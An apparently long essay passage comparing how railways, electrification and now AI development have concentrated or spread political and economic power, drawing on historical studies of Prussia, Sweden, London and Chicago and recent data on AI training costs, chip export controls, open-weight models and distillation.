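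The two countries therefore built different networks. By 1850 the United States had more than 14,000 kilometres of track, or 6 for every 10,000 inhabitants, while Prussia had 3,000, or 1.8 for every 10,000. American lines were cheap, quick to build and varied, while Prussian ones were expensive, carefully engineered and much more alike. Prussian companies dealt with a single central government, which made it easier for them to form a national association and agree on standards. Similar efforts failed in the United States, where each state had its own rules. Many southern railways did not move their rails to match the northern gauge until 1886.

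Up to this point, institutions explain most of the difference, roughly as T = h(I) predicts. But the railways also put pressure on the institutions. In 1847 the Prussian king finally called the provincial assemblies together and asked them to approve a large railway loan. They refused without regular powers of their own, and revolution followed in March 1848. Bad harvests and the revolution in Paris surely mattered at least as much as the loan, but the king had to turn to the assemblies because he needed money for railways.

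The outcome was a constitution imposed by the king and a parliament with enough standing to approve state borrowing. This constrained the government but also strengthened it. The government opened its first complete state line by 1852, owned about half of Prussia's railways by the 1870s, and bought up the main private companies in the 1880s. It also used its new influence over the railways against its opponents. From 1849 officials kept files on railway employees with democratic opinions, and the minister responsible, August von der Heydt, forced an elected director of the Düsseldorf–Elberfeld line to resign for being a democrat.

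By the end of the century both countries had huge national railway systems run by professional managers, and railway politics had become national too. In the United States, Congress passed a law regulating railways in 1887. Dunlavy attributes much of this convergence to railways' high fixed costs. A railway has to pay for its track whether one train uses it or fifty, so a company with more traffic can charge less, which gives companies a strong reason to merge.

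### Where the fixed costs came from

In a 1995 review of *Politics and Industrialization*, the political scientist Gerald Berk thought this conclusion premature. His research on American railways had persuaded him that their costs depended as much on disputed rules of corporate law as on the technology.

Suppose a railway must pay $100,000 a year regardless of traffic: $40,000 for track and stations and $60,000 in interest on its bonds. If each carload of freight brings in $10 more than it costs to carry, the company needs 10,000 carloads a year to break even. If it goes bankrupt and a judge halves the interest, it needs only 7,000. It then has less reason to buy neighbouring railways to gain traffic, although its engines and rails are the same as before. American railways often went bankrupt, so judges often had to make decisions of this kind, and also had to decide whether to keep a failed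 system together or break it up.

This is a good objection to treating "high fixed costs" as a fact about railway technology, but it's less clear that it refutes Dunlavy's conclusion. Prussia had different corporation law and still reached a large managed system, when the state bought the companies, which suggests that something besides American judges favoured such systems. Two cases can't settle the matter, especially as railway engineers and officials in each country read about what the other was doing.

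Even if Dunlavy is right about the convergence, an important difference remained in whom the railways answered to. An American railway president answered to shareholders and bondholders, within limits that courts and regulators set. *Escaping the Periphery* describes the regulation of American freight rates as an effort to make private companies serve public aims, in this case manufacturing in the West. The head of a Prussian state railway answered to a minister, and the minister to the king. The railway's profits went to the Prussian treasury, which gave the government income without new taxes.

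### What happened when the railway reached a minority region

Governments often hoped that railways would hold their countries together. In 1863 Russia sent troops along the new line from St Petersburg to Warsaw against a Polish uprising. France used railways to bring schools, soldiers and the French language to its provinces, and for a long time scholars treated France as typical.

Pengl, Müller-Crepon and colleagues (2025), in *The Train Wrecks of Modernization*, tested this across most of Europe from 1816 to 1945. They combined 73 historical maps of where ethnic groups lived with yearly railway maps drawn by two French train enthusiasts. Each of their 13,007 observations is one minority's territory within one state in one year, such as the Polish part of Russia in 1860. They recorded whether, in that year, a group first claimed autonomy or independence, a separatist civil war began, or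 the territory broke away.

Pengl and colleagues relied mainly on a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose separatist events rise from 1 to 3 per hundred years in regions that get a railway, and from 1 to 1.5 over the same period in regions that do not. The estimated effect of the railway is the difference between the two increases, 2 minus 0.5, or 1.5. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the railway. They found mostly similar trends in the years before the railways arrived, which makes that assumption more believable.

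Their basic estimates are as follows, for every hundred years that one region is observed:

| Event | Average number | Change after the first railway |
|---|---|---|
| Any separatist event | 1.12 | +1.49 |
| First claim to autonomy or independence | 0.57 | +0.63 |
| Start of a separatist civil war | 0.44 | +0.83 |
| Successful secession | 0.13 | +0.02 |

The increase in all events is larger than their average, so the first railway roughly doubled the probability of a separatist movement. The effect began immediately, was still growing after about 35 years, and faded from around the fiftieth year. Pengl and colleagues found no later period in which railways made separatism less likely than before. Railways had much less effect on successful secession. The basic estimate is close to zero, although another version of the method gives a small positive effect.

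Governments might have built railways where they expected trouble, in which case the railways would not have caused it. To address this, Pengl and colleagues simulated the lines each country would have built if it had wanted only to shorten journeys between its inhabitants. The simulation used where people lived in 1830, speeds of 6 km/h by foot or cart and 60 km/h by rail, and an amount of track based on what the country really built each year. It ignored military and commercial reasons for choosing a route. When they used the simulated lines to predict the real ones, the estimated effect was even larger, though less precise. This is strong evidence against the idea that planners' fears explain the result. It doesn't rule out other explanations, because places that were easy to connect may also have received more newspapers and schools as the century went on.

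The effect of railways on separatism depended on which places they connected. When new lines shortened the journey from a region to the national capital by a typical amount (one standard deviation), the yearly risk of a separatist event fell by 0.79 percentage points, or about 70% of the average. When they shortened journeys within the region by a typical amount, the risk rose by 0.34 points. Better access to the country's large markets made no clear difference. These estimates need stronger assumptions than the main one, but they make sense, because a line to the capital brings in inspectors and soldiers, while a line between provincial towns helps the people there meet each other.

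The effect of railways also depended on institutions, as D = f(T, I) would suggest. The first railway raised the yearly risk by about 3.1 percentage points in the poorest third of cases, compared with 1.0 in the richest third. The effect was also larger where the minority was large and where governments were bad at collecting taxes, as in the Russian and Ottoman empires. The data exclude the British Isles, and therefore Ireland, which had many railways and eventually became independent from a rich state.

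### Inspectors and agitators on the same trains

Sweden had no large separatist movement, which makes it easier to see what railways did for the central government in other matters. The government appointed national school inspectors in 1861. It wanted permanent schools that taught history and geography as well as the catechism. Many parishes preferred cheap travelling schools, and many priests thought the catechism was enough. The inspectors could do little more than publish embarrassing reports. One inspector spent 262 days of 1862 away from home, often in a carriage on terrible roads.

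By 1868 some inspectors could take the train. In districts with a station, where the inspector also lived near one, the share of children in permanent schools was about 17 percentage points higher than elsewhere, compared with an average of 35%. The gap remains substantial after adjustment for wealth, towns and distance from Stockholm. A station in the district made little difference if the inspector had no station near home. This is evidence against the explanation that railways simply made places richer or more modern, since that should have raised the share wherever the inspector lived. The evidence that railways also changed what children studied is weaker.

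The parishes also used technology for their own purposes. A stationmaster's son remembered that whenever the inspector got off the train, his father ran to the telephone to warn the schools.

There is similar evidence from the United States, where Teso and Mastrorocco found that as travel from Washington to a county became quicker, more federal officials worked there and fewer lost their jobs, according to Kellogg Insight's *How the Railroad Laid the Tracks for Modern Government*. Earlier in the century, new bosses replaced distant staff with people they trusted, but they had less need to once they could check on staff. This does not mean that Washington planned the change. Zachary Callen's book, reviewed by Bean (2018) in *Railroads and American Political Development*, starts with towns and states building railways and disputes the familiar story that the federal government used them to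 expand steadily.

Swedish trains also carried people who wanted to change the government. *Transportation Technology, Individual Mobility and Social Mobilisation* (Melander 2020) tracks temperance societies, free churches, trade unions and left-wing parties in 2,277 municipalities from 1881 to 1910. These movements all demanded that more people have the vote. By 1910 they had about 700,000 members in a country of 5.5 million.

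Towns near a railway might have had more of these movements anyway, so Melander used their distance from routes planned in the 1840s and 1850s. Those plans were never carried out as drawn, but they influenced where later lines went. Doubling a municipality's distance from the railway lowered the probability that it had any of these movements by 9 percentage points, compared with an average of 51%. Passenger arrivals predicted whether the movements spread, but freight volumes did not. This fits accounts that the movements recruited mostly through visits by preachers and agitators.

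The share of municipalities with a movement rose from 12% in 1881 to 76% in 1910, but Melander attributes only about a tenth of that rise to better railway access. The law explains part of the rest, since agitators have more reason to travel to the next town if they expect a hearing there than if they expect to be arrested.

The two Swedish findings are compatible because power can move to the capital and still become less concentrated, in the sense that the government has to satisfy more people. Railways helped move decisions from the parish to Stockholm. They also helped people outside Stockholm organise and demand a say in those decisions, and by 1921 nearly all adult Swedes could vote for parliament.

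### Armies of millions

Railways also increased the number of people a government needed. Before railways, soldiers could walk to war, but wagons had to carry their ammunition and any food they could not get from nearby farms. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage point out in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012) that an army of millions would soon have starved. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they had used up the local food. Railways removed this limit, and armies could grow to a tenth of the population or more. Volunteers and the poor alone could not fill armies of that size, so governments had to recruit from most of society.

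Onorato and colleagues tested this with data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. If the idea of the "nation in arms" created mass armies, army sizes should have jumped after the French Revolution of 1789. They found no clear jump across the great powers then, but a large one after 1859, when France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war. Countries with longer railway networks also mobilised more of their people. Causation could also run the other way, since a government that wanted a big army might have built more railways. They answer that governments expecting war usually took over railways or changed their routes, and only rarely built more track. Ideas may still have mattered, because the link between railways and army size was stronger where more people could read, and they treat literacy as a rough sign of national feeling. *Technology and the Era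 of the Mass Army* (2014) is the published version and keeps the main conclusions.

A mass army gives citizens something to bargain with. Onorato and colleagues cite research that links the mass wars of the twentieth century to higher taxes on the rich and the growth of the welfare state, though they don't test these links themselves. The bargaining did not always succeed. From 1871, all adult German men had equal votes for the national parliament, but in Prussian elections the votes of the rich counted for far more than those of the poor until 1918. The same railways carried soldiers to the front under both voting systems, so railways alone can't explain the difference. Whatever bargaining power mass armies gave citizens also lasted only as long as governments needed so many soldiers.

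### Obedience inside the railway

Railways imposed unusually strict discipline on their workers, as Engels had argued. By 1900 a railway worker in Pennsylvania and one in Prussia wore similar uniforms, followed similar rule books and reported to similar superiors. But very different people in the two countries could overrule the men who ran the railways.

That discipline did not make railway workers politically obedient, and if anything it gave them more power when they disobeyed, because everyone else depended on the trains. In October 1905 a strike on the Russian railways grew into a general strike that paralysed the country. Nicholas II, who had ruled without a parliament, promised an elected one before the month was out. A few months later, troops still loyal to him travelled along the Trans-Siberian Railway from station to station, arresting and shooting strikers.

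## Did electrification favour central control?

An electricity supplier, like a railway, has to pay for its equipment whether or not anyone uses it. It also has to generate most of its power at the moment customers want it, because storing electricity in bulk has nearly always cost too much. If a whole city turns on its lights at six, the generators have to be running by then, and many may stand idle until the next evening.

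### Why large systems were cheaper

The load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand, measures how fully a supplier uses its equipment. Suppose a town's lamps draw 1,000 kilowatts for six hours every evening and nothing at other times. Their average demand is 250 kilowatts, so the load factor is 25%. A factory that draws 1,000 kilowatts for ten hours during the day has a load factor of about 42%. Two separate suppliers would need generators for 2,000 kilowatts between them. If the factory closes before the lamps come on, a single supplier could serve both with 1,000 kilowatts. Its load factor would be 67%, and it would need half as much generating equipment for every unit it sold. In winter the two demands would overlap, so the saving would be smaller.

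Suppliers could exaggerate this benefit. *Electricity supply in the UK*, a chronology from the industry's Electricity Council, describes an estate of 500 working-class houses, each with appliances that could draw 8.6 kilowatts. When demand on the power stations was highest, the houses drew only 0.2 kilowatts each, and Hull's city engineer concluded that households deserved a low price. But every house had a coal fire and boiler, so the families may have left their electric cookers off in winter. Later research found that households' demand at the peak rose in proportion to the electricity they used.

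Large modern stations also burned less coal per kilowatt-hour. London's Bow station used 4.7 pounds with its old steam engines and 1.81 pounds in 1927, after its owners had installed turbines (Bloomfield and Bloomfield, 2023, *The London Electricity Board Area*).

The wires gave suppliers an even stronger reason to combine. If two companies each lay a cable along the same street and split the customers, those customers pay for two cables when one would do. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one supplier can serve all of it more cheaply than two or more could. The term describes costs, not who the supplier should be or whom it should answer to.

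In the 1880s, engineering often favoured small systems. Many early suppliers used direct current, which they could not send economically beyond about a mile and a half, so a city needed a station in every neighbourhood. Alternating current removed this limit, because transformers could raise its voltage to send it long distances and lower it again for customers. Someone judging electricity by its first decade might have thought it naturally local.

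### Chicago, Berlin and London

*Networks of Power* (Hughes, 1983) compares how electricity supply developed in Chicago, Berlin and London between 1880 and 1930. Engineers in all three cities could buy much the same machines, but Chicago and Berlin came to rely on a few large power stations and London on dozens of small ones. In 1912 the English firm Parsons installed a 25,000-kilowatt generator in Chicago, at a time when few entire power stations in London could produce 10,000 kilowatts.

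Bloomfield and Bloomfield count 44 suppliers in the London area that year, 28 of them local authorities and 16 companies. The County of London had 38 public power stations, while New York City, with a similar population, had nine. Six companies shared the City of Westminster. Neighbouring suppliers often used different voltages and frequencies, which made it hard to share power. Standardisation took so long that more than 44,000 customers in London still received direct current in 1959.

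The law had encouraged this fragmentation. Under the Electric Lighting Act of 1882, each supplier needed permission to serve a defined area, and London had 39 local government units that could become such areas. A local authority could buy out a private company after 21 years, a period Parliament extended to 42 years in 1888. The permits barred suppliers from merging. In 1898 the chairman of a parliamentary committee asked the engineer William Preece how many power stations he would give London if he were an autocrat starting afresh. Preece said four or five, while central London alone had 22 in 1897.

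Caution about very large stations made some sense at first. In 1888 the engineer Sebastian Ferranti began building a huge one at Deptford to send power into central London at 10,000 volts. Objectors told an official inquiry that an accident there might stop the whole supply, and the inquiry gave his company exclusive territory only south of the Thames. In 1890 a fire at a substation left customers without power for two months, and by 1894 the company was in receivership.

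By 1905 this kind of engineering was much more reliable. Manufacturers and engineers, including Charles Merz, asked Parliament to let them supply much of London from two large stations. The London County Council, which wanted to reorganise the supply itself, helped to defeat the bill, and defeated it again in 1906, when about 30 current or former council members were MPs. Private companies also had reasons to resist change. The Westminster company kept 38.6% of its revenue as profit in 1900–01, and its franchise ran until 1931. Several of these bodies could block a plan for London, but none had the power to impose one.

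Hughes titled his chapter on London "The Primacy of Politics" and his chapter on Chicago "The Dominance of Technology". Spinuzzi (2004) criticises him for treating technology and politics as separate forces, and Chicago's history supports the criticism. Samuel Insull, who ran the Chicago Edison company, merged about twenty local suppliers. In 1897 a group of aldermen set up a rival company with a 50-year franchise, apparently to make Insull buy it. But Insull had already secured exclusive rights to buy the leading American manufacturers' equipment in Chicago, so the aldermen could not equip their company and sold him the franchise cheaply. Insull's large generators did save money, but whatever monopoly he had was partly the result of a contract and a city council vote.

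In Berlin, a private company supplied electricity under a contract that gave the city a share of its revenue, until the city bought it out in 1915. Tulane Law School's *What's Old Is New Again* credits Berlin with striking a bargain between capital, industry and democratically elected leaders, and treats London as the outlier. Berlin was less democratic than this suggests, because rich people's votes counted for far more than poor people's in its council elections. Berlin shows that a city could get large power stations by negotiating with one company, but it is poor evidence that the arrangement gave ordinary Berliners more say.

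The philosopher Daniel Little adds in *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) that London's fragmented supply held back its industry, while Chicago's output grew rapidly. This may be true, but Chicago was growing fast for many reasons, and large factories in London often generated their own power.

### How Britain got a national grid

Dafoe uses Britain as a second example of competition overriding a local preference. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he cites Hughes's argument that small local systems suited British ideas of democracy. He says these systems lasted until the Second World War, when they became too expensive and Britain adopted more of a national grid.

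The dates don't fit a wartime origin for central control of Britain's electricity. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board to build a national grid in 1926, thirteen years before the Second World War. Workers put up the first tower in 1928 and finished the initial network in 1934. From January 1935 the grid was in full commercial operation in most of the country. By 1938 the share of spare generating plant had fallen from 80% to about 15%, and generating costs had fallen by 24%, according to *Electricity supply in the UK*. Nationalisation came in 1948, three years after the war.

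The First World War fits Dafoe's theory better. Demand for electricity nearly doubled, coal was short, and the Woolwich council's sales rose from 2.2 million kilowatt-hours in 1911 to 34.7 million in 1918, largely because of the arsenal there. A government report in 1917 criticised duplicated stations and wasted coal. But Parliament still removed the compulsory powers from the reform bill of 1919, so the new Electricity Commissioners had to rely on persuasion, and suppliers spent years defending their territories. The decisive law came after more than seven years of peace. Economic rivalry may have helped bring it about, but there was no wartime emergency to force it through.

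Coleman (2019), in *Security of Supply*, notes that a grid could also carry power around a district where an enemy had bombed a station or workers were on strike, and that the plan dates from the year of the General Strike. The strike cannot have prompted the plan, since the government had asked Lord Weir's committee to review electricity supply in 1925, the year before. Still, a government that could bring in power from elsewhere had less to fear from a strike at one station.

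The Central Electricity Board ran the transmission lines and bought power from selected stations, which companies and councils continued to own (Science Museum Group, *Central Electricity Board 1926*). The Board then sold the power wholesale to local suppliers. Britain had 479 public generating stations in 1926–27, and more than 150 had shut by the start of 1934, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1934). Local ownership was much more durable. In London and the surrounding counties, 43 local authorities were still supplying electricity in 1944, the same number as in 1925.

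Later changes in ownership followed elections more closely than changes in engineering. The Labour Party proposed nationalisation in 1932 and carried it out after winning the 1945 election. A Conservative government reversed nationalisation, splitting the state generating board into a grid company and separate generating companies in 1990, as Science Museum Group's *Central Electricity Generating Board* describes. The industry passed largely to private shareholders, while the pylons stayed in place.

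### One kind of network, several kinds of owner

Other countries also connected large power stations to wide networks, under owners who answered to very different people.

| System | Size | Who could replace those in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Private holding companies in the United States | The eight largest controlled about 73% of the investor-owned industry in 1932 | Whoever held the voting shares at the top |
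| American rural cooperatives | About 13% of American customers in 2017 | The customers, with one vote each |
| Tennessee Valley Authority | About 10 million people today | The US president, with the Senate's consent |
| Soviet regional stations | 30 planned in 1920 | The Communist Party leadership |

The holding companies, including Insull's, were far larger than the savings from big generators could explain. Suppose an electricity company has $100 million in capital, a quarter of it from voting shares and the rest from bonds and non-voting shares. Just over $12.5 million in voting shares is enough to control it. If a holding company raises that money in the same proportions, about $1.6 million is enough to control the holding company. With a second holding company above the first, controlling the original company takes only about $200,000. The financier at the top may then control suppliers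 with unconnected networks in a dozen states.

Insull's group collapsed in 1932. Three years later, Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act, which required regulators to break up holding companies with scattered utilities and generally limit each company to one connected system. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. Large power stations and long transmission lines stayed in place under the law, so the technology had not required the concentration of control that the law removed. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

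Private companies had also neglected the countryside, where a mile of wire might reach only two or three customers. In 1935 about one American farm in ten had mains electricity. The federal government began lending to farmer-owned cooperatives, and by the mid-1950s more than nine in ten farms had electricity. The cooperatives' members elect the board, although in many cooperatives few of them vote. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933, sells most of its power to cities and cooperatives, which resell it. Even in 2017, investor-owned companies served only about 72% of American customers.

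The Bolsheviks built a centralised electricity system because they already ran a centralised state. Lenin described communism as Soviet power plus the electrification of the whole country, and his government's plan of 1920 called for 30 large regional stations within ten to fifteen years. Annual output rose from about half a billion kilowatt-hours in 1921 to 13.5 billion in 1932. The Bolsheviks had dispersed Russia's elected assembly in January 1918, almost three years before they adopted the plan, so the Soviet case does not show that large power stations lead to dictatorship.

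According to *Structures of Power*, colonial India's railways and canals reflected a single idea of what the state was for, but its electricity systems varied widely because provincial governments had authority over them and princes kept some freedom under indirect rule.

Prices also varied. Hughes wrote that Insull used low prices to attract ordinary households, while Berlin's supplier concentrated on industry and transport and London's companies sold expensive light to hotels and the rich. In 1925–26 the company serving St James's sold 1,739 kilowatt-hours per resident, while Southwark's council, across the river, sold 39. Offices and clubs account for some of that gap, but owners also had choices. In 1934, for example, Fulham's council offered its customers an electric cooker, a water heater or wash boiler, and an iron, all installed and maintained free.

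Interconnection and scale spread almost everywhere, and they required authority inside the system. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, so someone must be able to tell stations when to start and stop. On 29 July 1934 three large generators in London failed while some lines were out of service for maintenance. The remaining stations could not carry the load, and much of south-east England lost power for up to two hours. A grid with no one coordinating its stations would fail far more often. In Winner's terms this authority is a strict requirement, but an internal one. The controller can work for a minister, a company or a cooperative, and the technology did not determine which, or what customers would pay.

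### More power, more strikes

Electricity also changed what workers could demand. *More Power to the People* (Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, 2021) examines strikes in 2,470 Swedish parishes in the early twentieth century. The share of parishes with a grid connection rose from less than 5% in 1906 to more than 40% by 1916.

Industrial towns might have had more electricity and more strikes without one causing the other. Molinder and colleagues therefore used a power line that the Swedish state built to connect two large hydroelectric plants, Olidan in the west and Älvkarleby in the east, much as Melander used planned railway routes. The location of waterfalls largely determined where the plants were built, so many parishes got early access to electricity because they lay between the plants. Most of these parishes were rural and had little industry, but being on the route might also have affected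 strikes in ways unrelated to electricity.

Strikes increased after electricity arrived. Most were what Molinder and colleagues call offensive strikes, in which workers demand improvements such as higher wages or shorter hours rather than resist job losses or pay cuts. These were most common in industries that needed more workers. Electric motors did threaten some jobs, especially on farms, where a motor that cost less than an unskilled worker's yearly wage could do the threshing. But workers are much better placed to win a strike when employers are competing to hire them than when their jobs are disappearing, and more so if a stoppage would leave expensive machines idle.

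Electric motors strengthened some workers and weakened others, depending on whether employers needed more of them. In Sweden, workers could also turn their stronger position into organised demands because many already belonged to unions. Their gains give no reason to expect similar gains from a technology that reduces demand for nearly all kinds of work.

### Electricity, armies and AI

Electrification changed the power of states more slowly than people at the time expected. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) use electrification to study what happens when armies adopt a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and works best alongside changes in other technologies. Armies and navies got searchlights, telephones, radio, better control of their guns and factories that could make far more weapons, rather than the electric rays of destruction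 that writers in the 1890s had predicted.

Electricity did not transform American manufacturing until the 1920s, some forty years after the first practical dynamos and light bulbs. The US Navy could have had radio in 1899 but took another fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Radio would let an admiral ashore make decisions that a captain out of reach of headquarters had made himself.

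Ding and Dafoe argue that countries with a strong civilian electrical industry gained most. Before the First World War, an American army electrician earned about $40 a month and a civilian one about $100, so armies had to draw on skills and equipment from outside. Britain could do this, but Russia could not. Russia's electricity output per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans read Russian marching orders sent by radio and took about 100,000 prisoners.

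Russia was also poorer and perhaps worse organised, so Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with submarines, a narrower technology from the same years. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, which suggests that poverty and poor organisation do not explain the whole gap in electricity. The comparison helps, but it covers only two countries and two technologies. Russian generals also made many mistakes at Tannenberg that more telephones would not have prevented.

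Applied to AI, the argument implies that a wide base of engineers and firms will matter more to a state than a few star researchers or a single superweapon. It also implies that armies might not feel AI's full effects until around the 2050s, if AI followed electricity's timetable from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s.

The forecast of slow change is the weakest part of the comparison. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings to get the most out of electric motors, whereas an office can try a new AI model on the computers it already has. Ministries and armies will still need time to change their rules and habits, as the US Navy did with radio. But AI companies already use their models in research on new ones, whereas electricity could not design a better generator or retrain an electrician. Ding and Dafoe themselves caution that some AI systems can act autonomously, which electricity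 cannot, and that military competition has changed since the nineteenth century.

Their study also concerns power between states and hardly covers who rules within them. There, the two technologies also differ in how much control a supplier has over what its customers produce. A power company can cut off a newspaper's electricity, but it can't otherwise control what the paper prints. A company that supplies an AI model can change what the model writes for every user overnight.

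## Does the way AI is built keep it in few hands?

A supplier has that much control over what people write only while those people have no good alternative. Whether they have one depends on how hard it is to build a leading model, copy one or catch up with one. Some obstacles are physical and would be the same under any government. Others come from costs, company decisions or laws, and a board or a parliament could remove some of them within a year.

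### The cost of being first

Training a leading model already costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of hardware and energy for the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold each year since 2016. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

Advanced AI is in few hands mostly for economic reasons. Models improve fairly predictably when developers use more compute, so each company has a reason to outspend the others. The price of being first therefore depends on how much rivals spend. If every company halved its spending, the best model would be worse than it is now, but one company would still lead. A developer willing to come second can spend much less. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in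 late 2024, used about $5.6 million worth of chip time. That figure excludes salaries and all the earlier experiments, which would be a large part of a newcomer's costs.

High costs shut out most universities, small firms and poor countries, but not large governments. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the European Union plans seven "gigafactories" (large computing centres) for about €30 billion. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, argues that power over AI lies with whoever controls the finance, chips and cloud services that everyone else needs. On this view, a country such as Spain or Chile could use AI in every ministry and still have little say over it. The paper is conceptual and presents no data, so it can't show how much say such a country loses.

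### Chips and export controls

The supply of chips is more concentrated than the supply of models. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for training, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

Physics makes such a machine very hard to build, but it doesn't limit the world to one manufacturer. ASML's position comes from decades of investment and from suppliers who have learned to make parts that nobody else can. This is what Hughes calls momentum. A rival could probably catch up with enough money and time, and China is spending heavily to do so.

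Governments have used these bottlenecks. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, declined to renew ASML's licence to ship one of its most advanced machines to China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These rules can change quickly. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds.

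About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Export controls explain only part of this gap, since American companies also had more money to spend on chips. New capacity is doubling every nine months, so a country's share could change within a few years if its purchases changed.

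A shortage of chips can also push a company towards openness. The Chinese developer Moonshot unveiled its model Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. It still planned to publish the model's weights. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that this made practical sense because other companies could then run the model on their own chips. If that was Moonshot's reason, export controls intended to keep advanced AI out of Chinese hands may have contributed to its decision to make an advanced model available to everyone.

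### Does training need one big site?

During training, thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, and distance slows this. Developers therefore put the chips close together, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Unlike local power lines, data centres are not a natural monopoly, because two companies can each build one without duplicating a network. But few companies can get the land, money and grid connection they need.

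Better software can relax the physical limit. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described a training method called DiLoCo, in which separate groups of chips run independently for long stretches before their results are combined. With eight groups, it matched ordinary training in their tests while communicating about 500 times less. A year later, the company Prime Intellect used a similar approach to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents. Large open-weight models now have a trillion weights or more, so the project demonstrated the approach but did not produce a model that rivaled those of the leading companies.

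Decentralised training would let a group of universities pool the chips they already have, but it wouldn't give them more chips. It would probably weaken governments' control over AI more than it would weaken the largest companies, because officials can find one enormous building much more easily than a hundred ordinary ones.

Local people can also try to block large sites. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents were worried about utility bills, water and air pollution.

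These voters used real political power, since they could block what some of the world's richest companies wanted. But a town can only refuse a building on its own land. The company can try the next county or another country, and the town has no say in what the models do or who may use them. If many towns refuse, sites that already have permission become more valuable, which could give the companies that own them an advantage over newcomers.

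### Copies that nobody can recall

Training an advanced AI model is expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. Whether a company publishes its models' weights probably affects who controls AI more than any other feature of company design. Governments could also forbid or require publication by law.

Once developers release a model's weights, they can no longer monitor users or ban them, as the UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Running the model themselves also protects users from the developer, who can't change or discontinue their copy.

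However, the usefulness of a copied model depends on the chips available to run it. A ministry that can run a hundred copies at once is much weaker than a company that can run a million copies of the same model. Chips therefore still matter once the weights are freely available, though less for small tasks than for large ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of leading models within a year.

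### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation lets a developer copy much of what a stronger model does without obtaining its weights, because the model's answers contain much of what its maker paid to learn. A company can limit this by blocking suspicious accounts or hiding the model's reasoning, but it can't keep every competitor from reading the answers it sells to the public.

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, is common and isn't illegal in itself. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

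Nobody outside these companies knows how much distillation has helped them. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official says Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several. American officials have an interest in the first explanation, because it implies that export controls worked and that the Chinese companies got around them by other means.

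Rivals can distill a model only if they can query it. If a company kept its best model for its own research and sold access only to an older one, rivals could distill only the older one. A few executives could then cut off one of the main ways AI spreads, without any change in the technology.

### How far behind are the followers?

The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones is a rough measure of how fast AI spreads. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured it by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached each leading open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

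The lag between open-weight and closed models depends on the date chosen. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day afterwards because no better open-weight model came out. The lag also depends heavily on the capability tested. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* finds a longer one in cybersecurity.

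| What was compared | When | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months on average |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | About 4 months on average |
| General capability (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Cybersecurity (AI Security Institute) | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

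Developers can tune a model to do well on tests whose questions are public, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, probably had the best hacking abilities of any open-weight model when it was released, but was well behind the strongest closed American models.

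Kimi K3.1 Pro looked even closer to the leading models on a different index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that only one of them outscored it when it became available in October. It cost half as much as that model. So "about three months" fairly summarizes the lag in general ability, but is probably too short for the abilities that matter most in a conflict. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. If the leading companies are privately using much stronger models, the real lag is longer than any of these figures.

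### Who gains from falling prices?

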